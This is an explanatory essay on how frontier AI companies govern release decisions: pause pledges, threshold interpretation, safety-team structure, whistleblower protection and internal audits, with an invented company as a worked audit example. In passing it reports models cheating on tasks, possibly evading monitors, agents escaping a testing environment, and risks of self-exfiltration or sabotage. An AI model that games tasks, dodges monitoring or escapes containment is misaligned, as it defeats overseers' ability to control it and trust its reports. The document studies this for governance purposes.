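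The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, without the approval that Anthropic needs from its board and trust.

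In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version of its framework said the response "may" involve a hold. It also said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised in 2025 to "stop development" of a critical model whose risks it couldn't reduce, but by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted it among the four companies retreating from their commitments.

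OpenAI's promise was first seriously tested in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training aimed at preparing models for release and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI stopped some work before it was certain, but its own managers decided which work to stop, when the evidence was strong enough for the formal label, and what would count as adequate safeguards.

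### Would stopping alone reduce the risk?

Critics object to the timing of these changes. In 2023, no model was near a threshold, so companies could promise to pause without giving anything up. They rewrote their promises as models approached the point at which keeping them would have been expensive. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. Still, the changes in wording are public, so readers can check them for themselves.

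Williams and Freund are more sympathetic to Anthropic, but they too think dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have signaled to governments that Anthropic believed the danger was serious. They expect much less alarm from a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high and then justifies the release.

Anthropic replies that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a ruinous pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), on the news site ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI made a similar case in December 2026.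 OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before going beyond agreed limits. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose a competitor already sells a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Withholding a second model with the same ability would not protect many people, because the novice can use the first. Loss of control is different, since each company's model adds its own chance of an accident. If two companies each run a 2% risk in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 4%. If one company stops and the other continues, the chance falls to 2%.

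To defend going ahead in the second case, a company has to claim that its absence would make the others more dangerous, perhaps because nobody careful would be left to set an example or advise governments. That could be true if the company paused for years, but it's hard to believe of a six-week pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training on their own in 2026. The competitive argument is therefore a much better reason to limit how long a company promises to stop than to drop the promise.

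Some commitments depend little on what competitors do. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could guarantee a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require board approval for the most capable models. Neither would make Anthropic lose its lead. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and the new reports made them view the change more favourably. If they are right that Anthropic was never likely to pause, the old pledge protected the public less than it appeared to.

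Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the alternative option of everyone pausing at once. But the Future of Life Institute notes that no company has committed to going first, and that the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

### Whoever interprets the threshold makes the decision

A framework can name one person as the decision-maker while someone else effectively makes the decision. If the rules require a safeguard once a model crosses a threshold, the person who judges whether it has crossed largely decides whether the company must use the safeguard. A vaguer threshold gives that person more discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

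Under Anthropic's policy in early 2026, for example, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confirming this was becoming difficult and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a new one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

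Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed at which AI as a whole improves. In April Anthropic said it meant the second.

If, for simplicity, half of AI progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from additional computing power, a model that doubles researchers' output doubles only the first half. Total progress then runs at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 times the old speed. The model crosses the threshold on the first reading, which measures researchers' output, but falls well short on the second, which measures total progress.

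Now suppose a later model triples researchers' output. Everyone at the company agrees on that figure and on the meaning of the threshold, but not on how much of AI progress comes from researchers:

| Share of progress from researchers' ideas | Calculation | Speed of progress | Has the model crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 | 1.8 times | No |
| 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 | 2.0 times | Just |
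| 60% | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 | 2.2 times | Yes |

Testing the model cannot settle which percentage is right, and reasonable economists could defend any of the three, so the executive who picks one decides the matter. The executive may be sincere, but knows which answer will delay the launch. A board member who sees only the conclusion would not know that there had been a choice.

When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic no longer has to give the public a case for the model's safety. It only has to try to reach the relevant goals in its own published plan. As Anthropic intended, this makes it somewhat less tempted to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but it also means that finding a model has crossed it provides less protection.

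A company can limit the power of whoever interprets its thresholds by deciding in advance what happens when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI presents this as an example of past caution, not as a rule.

OpenAI's new monitoring comes closer to a rule. The system monitors the most capable models during training, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must halt the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). They can do this without the chief executive's permission, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false. The *Preparedness Framework* sets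 the opposite default for releases, because it lets the chief executive go ahead while the Safety Advisory Group is still waiting for an answer.

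## Placing safety teams and protecting staff who object

OpenAI's monitoring staff can halt a training process without asking anyone, which is unusual. Most safety staff can influence a decision only by giving evidence to someone more senior. Where they sit in the company, what resources they have and who can dismiss them affect how much they find out and what they risk by reporting bad news.

### What the different teams do

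A "safety team" can do any of at least five jobs, some of which have little to do with whether a company releases a model.

| Team | Its work | What it contributes to a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measures whether a model could help build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research | Most of the evidence on whether the model has crossed a threshold |
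| Misuse safeguards | Builds filters and monitoring against harmful use, and tries to break them | Evidence on whether the protections work |
| Alignment research | Looks for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect deception | Tests for deception and sabotage, though most of the research helps later models |
| Security | Protects the model's weights and the company's systems | Evidence on whether a thief could steal the model, or the model could get out |
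| Policy | Deals with governments and helps to write the safety framework | Little about any one model, but some influence over the thresholds |

A company that closes its policy team may still have the same evidence for its next release decision, but if it closes its testing team and nobody takes over the work, the chief executive cannot know what the next model can do.

### Inside research or outside it

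Safety staff can work under the executive in charge of building the models, or in a separate group whose head reports to the chief executive and can go directly to the board.

Testers inside the research organisation see a model while it is still training, know what data went into it, and can ask nearby engineers to fix problems. A separate, central group has to request this access, information and help, and may first see the model when it is almost finished. Such a group also risks collecting warnings that nobody acts on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes.

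Testers who work inside the research group lose independence. A tester who finds that a model has crossed a threshold delays the project of the person who sets her pay. Even without hiding anything, she might describe a doubtful result in mild terms or agree to repeat a test until the score improves. A tester in a separate group has a manager with less to lose from the delay.

Where a safety team should sit depends on its job. Alignment researchers want to change how the company trains its models, so they belong inside research. Capability testers judge the finished work, so they should report to someone other than the head of research, even if they sit among the researchers. A board committee could approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of testing, as boards often do for the head of internal audit. The testers would keep their access, and the head of research would lose the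 main way to pressure them.

### Staff, computing power, time and pay

An independent team can still lack the resources to do its job. Suppose a set of tests for biological risk needs 3,000 chip-days, the work 3,000 chips do in a day. A team with 100 chips needs 30 days, and a team with 300 needs ten. If both receive the final model 14 days before launch, the team with 300 chips can finish all the testing, while the other can finish less than half. Nobody has ordered the smaller team to skip anything, and its report may still look complete to a director who doesn't know which tests are missing.

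Companies disclose little about these resources. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2026 how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a centre that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

OpenAI seems to be leaving less time before launches. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to a memo seen by WIRED. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on its most capable public model only after staff across the company had started using it. The longest continuous access any of those testers had before release was between two and three weeks.

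OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, its name for work on catastrophic risks, at $550,000 a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). The salary suggests that OpenAI wanted a strong candidate, but it would be more useful to know who decides the holder's bonus and whether delaying a launch can reduce it.

### OpenAI's teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often and more publicly than its competitors. In 2023 it stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on the safe release of models, Preparedness assessed their dangers, and Superalignment looked for ways to control AI more capable than people.

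In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to its Superalignment team. Because the pledge covered only computing power the company already had, the amount was fixed while the company was growing very fast. If OpenAI's total computing power rose tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that the pledge had not given it a reliable supply. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that other safety staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left. Kokotajlo later told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about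 the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, disbanded in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and OpenAI moved the staff to other teams. Brundage thought that neither the company nor the world was ready, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He left because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, so his exit is poor evidence that anyone had overruled him.

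OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. The team had seven employees and promoted the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, OpenAI described it as a support unit whose work the whole company now shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it Superalignment's successor, but the two teams did different jobs. Closing Mission Alignment probably took little evidence away from release decisions. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

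The Preparedness team matters more, because it tests for the capabilities that trigger OpenAI's thresholds. It has had trouble keeping a leader. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and stepped down the following spring to return to engineering, working on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026.

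In July 2026 Chen put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately.

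At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team and divided its work by subject among existing teams. Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to studying recursive self-improvement. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told The Next Web that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks.

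Dividing the work puts specialists closer to the engineers, but some risks span more than one specialist's area. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a model with strong hacking skills that could also work alone for long periods, which might plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. A cybersecurity leader could accept the hacking skills and a self-improvement leader could accept the autonomy, even though the combination was intolerable. Jain would be responsible for spotting this, and reports to an executive in charge of both research and safety. The European code's standard arrangement would separate those two responsibilities.

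OpenAI still held back some of its training over Astra's hacking skills in August, under the new structure and within weeks of the reported break-up. But the company had just been very publicly embarrassed over Hugging Face, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do under less pressure.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

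### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has had prominent resignations, but it is not publicly known to have closed a major safety team. When the Future of Life Institute asked about its safety research, Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), safeguards and a "frontier red team" that tests for dangerous capabilities.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Many commentators suspected that the company had compromised on safety, but his letter warned more broadly of "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI (*'World in peril'*, 2026).

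Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached far more people. His post on X had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said that neither they nor their competitors were acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He particularly feared recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

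Coxon gave up the shares, so it is hard to doubt that he meant what he wrote. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was not on a safety team that someone had overruled. His resignation shows that a person who helped build the models thought the whole race too dangerous, but it is almost no help in judging how much authority Anthropic's safety staff have.

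Google DeepMind and Meta both place safety teams inside the organisations that build their models. In 2024, Google DeepMind gathered much of its safety research into an AI Safety and Alignment organisation within the laboratory that develops Gemini. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products. It now has a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment in Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

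### How staff can object

An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous usually starts with her manager. If that fails, she can turn to the legal department, an anonymous hotline or a member of the board, then to a regulator, and finally to the public. At each step, the people she reaches have less reason to protect the launch date but know less about the model, and she takes a larger personal risk.

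Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. After the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken any shares back. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them. In June 2024, current and former staff of several AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

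OpenAI now uses non-disparagement clauses only where it and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute. Its confidentiality clauses still limit what staff can say in public, but allow them to report concerns internally and to regulators. In July 2024, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Meta still enforces one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. An arbitrator has barred her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

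California's SB 53 protects staff who tell the authorities that their company has broken that law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. When someone raises a concern through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must send that person monthly updates on its investigation. Illinois's law has similar provisions.

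California limits these protections to "covered" employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a capability tester but probably not a pretraining researcher like Coxon, who may notice a dangerous change in a model before the testers do. The state's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported something illegal, but much of what worries staff at AI companies is legal. It would also be hard to show that a warning about the whole industry moving too fast describes a "specific" danger.

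Companies can offer more protection than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute scored their whistleblowing policies in mid-2026, from 0 to 10, on 29 points. Several of the points bear directly on disputes over dangerous models:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
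| Separate channel for complaints about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting to outside AI safety bodies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public if other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year after a case closes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 overall, and Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic publish a full policy.

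Anthropic scored zero for complaints about top executives, which is a serious gap because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably make its ordinary release decisions. Staff votes on a few company matters do not replace a private way to report the chief executive. Meta is developing a channel that will send reports of catastrophic risk to an internal governance function, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer is a poor choice of recipient because many of the reports would concern models built under that officer.

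A good written policy does not guarantee good treatment. Google has one of the highest scores, but a DeepMind engineer has filed a tribunal claim in Britain alleging that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's score of zero for contact with outside safety bodies became relevant within three months. At the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

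OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job.

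In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argue that the company was still writing its rules for such contacts during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. The three also deny leaking a story to the press.

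Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict details of a break-in, because they can help the next attacker. A company also can't keep staff who it honestly believes mishandled secrets. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the version in force that summer. It could also let the Safety and Security Committee, or someone the committee appoints, compare the messages with the rules.

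SB 53 may not help the researchers much, because it protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. Safety staff increasingly have to share evidence with such organisations. OpenAI's programme of embedded outside assessors, announced in November, includes discussions with employees, who need to know in advance what they may disclose.

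The dispute resembles one from 2024. That April, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, called his dismissal retaliation for whistleblowing. He said the alleged leak was a planning memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing confidential information. He also claimed that OpenAI's HR department regarded the board as hostile and kept important information from it. The commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that he had seen no denial of these claims. If they are true, access to the board did little to help staff when they most needed it.

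The effect on colleagues could outlast either dispute. The three researchers wrote that if conduct was normal one month and grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). A clear written rule on contact with outside assessors would probably reassure staff more than a general promise not to retaliate.

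### What resignations reveal about a team's power

A run of resignations can be a sign that a company's safety team is powerless, as people often conclude, because someone who could stop a dangerous launch would have less reason to leave. But safety staff also leave for the same reasons as other people, so resignations alone don't prove it.

If a company loses 15% of its technical staff in an ordinary year, a safety team of 40 will lose six people at that rate. Each of those departures may make the news, while six engineers leaving the advertising team would probably get no coverage. OpenAI was losing people from every part of the business in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists departures unrelated to safety as well as those of several safety leaders, and Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left by August. Competitors also recruit from one another.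 Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

People who resign over safety may have reasons other than their team's lack of power. Brundage wanted independence, and Coxon objected to the whole industry. A quiet team may also be weak, since its members may have stopped objecting or may be waiting for their shares to vest. Some critics stay at their companies. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition for a slower pace of AI development.

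Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person who left had produced evidence for release decisions and describes a specific decision. "I reported that the model had failed the test on Monday, and we launched on Thursday without changes" would be strong evidence. A general complaint about culture is weaker, though Robinson's deserves attention because he saw 12 launches from inside the company. It also helps to compare the safety team's turnover with that of other technical teams, and to check whether the company quickly replaces a leader with someone who has the same rank, staff and computing power. Two years of vacancies and short tenures at the head of Preparedness are in some ways more troubling than any one resignation.

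Companies could supply better evidence themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could also publish how many objections safety staff made to launches in a year, and how many led to a delay or change.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Internal messages that emerge in court could show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If safety staff recognised the signs and managers carried on regardless, the safety team lacked authority. If nobody recognised them, the problem was OpenAI's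 monitoring, and a safety team with more authority would have missed them too.

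## Checking that the company followed its own rules

An auditor could find out what a company did with its own safety warnings by comparing each decision with the company's rules while the records are fresh. This would be much faster than learning it through a lawsuit, which is also costly. Little outside checking at AI companies works this way. Testers mostly examine models, and testing a model's behaviour can't establish whether the people who released it followed the safety framework.

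### What a model test leaves out

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractors' exchanges with its models, 133 million in total (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A tester who asked the public version for help with a pathogen would probably have found the filters working, so someone had to check which users the filters covered to find the gap.

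Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

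METR (2026) ran into the same limit when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated on its tasks, and OpenAI told METR about other misbehaviour that its own monitoring had caught. METR found this reassuring, because a company that notices small misdeeds would probably notice large ones. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid the monitors. METR concluded that nobody can settle this by testing a model before release, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

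Reviewers can ask several different questions about a release:

| Check | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Test scores and transcripts |
| Compliance review | Did the company follow its safety framework? | Dated records and interviews |
| Adequacy review | Would the framework keep the risk low enough if the company followed it? | The framework and research on the risks |
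| Internal audit | Do the company's controls exist and work, whether or not the framework mentions them? | Potentially anything inside the company |

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between complying with a safety framework and having an adequate one. A company with a vague framework could pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. Another company may break a strict framework and release a model that turns out to be harmless only by luck, and its directors should still want to know about the breach.

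### The case for internal auditors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and take reports from whistleblowers. Such an auditor could have taken the listeria results straight to Blue Bell's board. Schuett saw no sign of an internal audit team at any frontier AI developer, although Alphabet has auditors who cover its whole business. He expected that the first developer to set one up would get most of the good publicity.

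Schuett left open what the team would do from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up that question. They start with what to audit, and compare three levels and a combination of them:

| Level | What the auditor checks | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
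| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and filters hold up under attack | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring, security and incident response work in live use | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can decide, escalate and override, and whether that works in practice | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Whether the directors' picture matches the technical risk | Slowly | High | Medium |

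A model-level audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards, and it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights. A system-level audit could have found the contractors without filters. Only a governance-level audit addresses who really decides. Gomez and colleagues rate its friction as low because it doesn't constrain any technical system. That seems optimistic, because an auditor who reports that the chief executive launched a model without telling the board will face a lot of resistance.

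The company also has to decide who does the checking. An in-house team knows the business and exposes fewer secrets, but its members' careers depend on the company and they may own its shares. An outside firm looks more independent but has to see material that the company would rather keep internal. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then give different people different levels of access.

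Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI companies than for most. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. A flaw in one approval could recur twice before anyone reported it. Continuous auditing would catch it, but safety staff would have to answer auditors' questions while preparing the next launch. They therefore recommend auditing different controls at different frequencies. For example, a company might review the board's role every year and its own monitoring every quarter.

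The hardest trade-off is how much access to give auditors. They can work from policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and incident records, or code and logs. Each step gives them better evidence but raises the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues list some protections, including access that expires and "clean rooms", closed environments in which auditors can examine sensitive material. But auditors can do a good deal without access to a model's weights, particularly when checking how a company approved a release.

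### Auditing one release gate

A release gate is the approval that a model needs before it goes out. Suppose that Northmere, the invented company whose model is getting good at AI research, launched a new model on June 15. Its framework has four rules for a launch:

- Staff run nine tests on the final version of the model.
- The chief risk officer makes a written recommendation.
- The chief executive decides in writing.
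- If the chief executive departs from the recommendation, the risk committee gets at least five days' notice before launch.

In July the head of internal audit checks whether Northmere followed its own rules. She first establishes which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision, which can be tricky because a framework can change within weeks. Anthropic, for example, put new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026. Then she asks for five records.

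| Record | Test | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, with dates and model versions | Match the tested file to the released file; count the tests; recalculate a few scores from the raw logs | Seven tests used the final version. Two biology tests used a version from May 20, before the last round of training |
| The recommendation | Check its author and date; compare it with earlier drafts | On June 5 the chief risk officer advised waiting two weeks to repeat the biology tests |
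| The decision | Check who signed it and when, and whether the reasons answer the recommendation | On June 8 the chief executive approved a launch on June 15, citing a customer's deadline |
| Any override | Compare the recommendation with the decision, without relying on the company's own list of overrides | The list is empty. The chief executive's office had recorded the decision as "accepted with changes" |
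| The notice to the board | Find out when it reached the risk committee, and read the minutes | The committee got it on June 17, on page 90 of a quarterly report |

She takes the dates from computer systems that the release team can't edit. She also interviews the chief risk officer alone, since there may be an unrecorded reason why a draft became milder between June 3 and June 5.

The five records cover only launches that went through the gate. To find the others, she uses the server logs to list every model that staff or customers used that year, then looks for each model's approval. This check would turn up Northmere's coding assistant, which switched to the new model without anyone proposing it as a research project.

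Checking only a few decisions would be risky. Suppose Northmere made 40 release decisions in the year, counting updates and internal launches, and the chief executive overrode the chief risk officer in three. The chance that a random sample of five contains none of the three is

37/40 × 36/39 × 35/38 × 34/37 × 33/36 ≈ 0.66.

She would report no overrides two times in three. Comparing a recommendation with a decision takes minutes, so she should do it for all 40 and run the slower tests on only a few.

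A finding that the company broke a rule states the rule, what happened, the cause, the consequence and the remedy. One might read: "The framework requires five days' notice to the risk committee when a launch departs from the chief risk officer's advice. The committee received notice two days after launch. The release form has no space to record an override, and no one was assigned to send the notice. The committee lost its chance to intervene. The chief executive's office will correct the form by August 1, and internal audit will check the next launch."

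The finding stands even if staff repeat the biology tests in July and the model passes. A missing record would also count as a failure, because an auditor can't assume that a recommendation existed. The auditor sends the finding to the risk committee. The chief executive can add a reply but can't edit the finding.

### Asking outsiders to check compliance

Northmere's audit might satisfy its directors, but the public would have to trust the company's account of it. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent outside party review whether a company follows its framework. They divide the design of such a review into six questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the public learns, what a failure means for the company's plans, and when reviews take place.

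The choices of who reviews the company, when they do it and how much they publish affect one another. An accounting firm knows how to test records but may not recognise a meaningless biology test, while AI evaluators have the opposite weakness, so a joint team makes sense. If a failed review can delay a launch, the review has to happen before the launch, and the reviewer will face the same deadline as the safety staff. A yearly review avoids that deadline but can only correct later decisions. Publishing every detail would help outsiders most, but a company that expects embarrassment may give the reviewer less information.

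By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they followed their own rules. Neither seems to have published the results of such a review. Illinois will require similar reviews from 2028.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed a good deal of outside scrutiny, mostly by METR. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, in effect a system-level audit, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed.

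In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that its updated review anticipated, so the company was still correcting the report while outsiders checked it.

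METR's review of Anthropic was the deepest, and ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate is shaky because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

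Anthropic's February threshold for automated research was a twofold speedup. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company expressed more doubt in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

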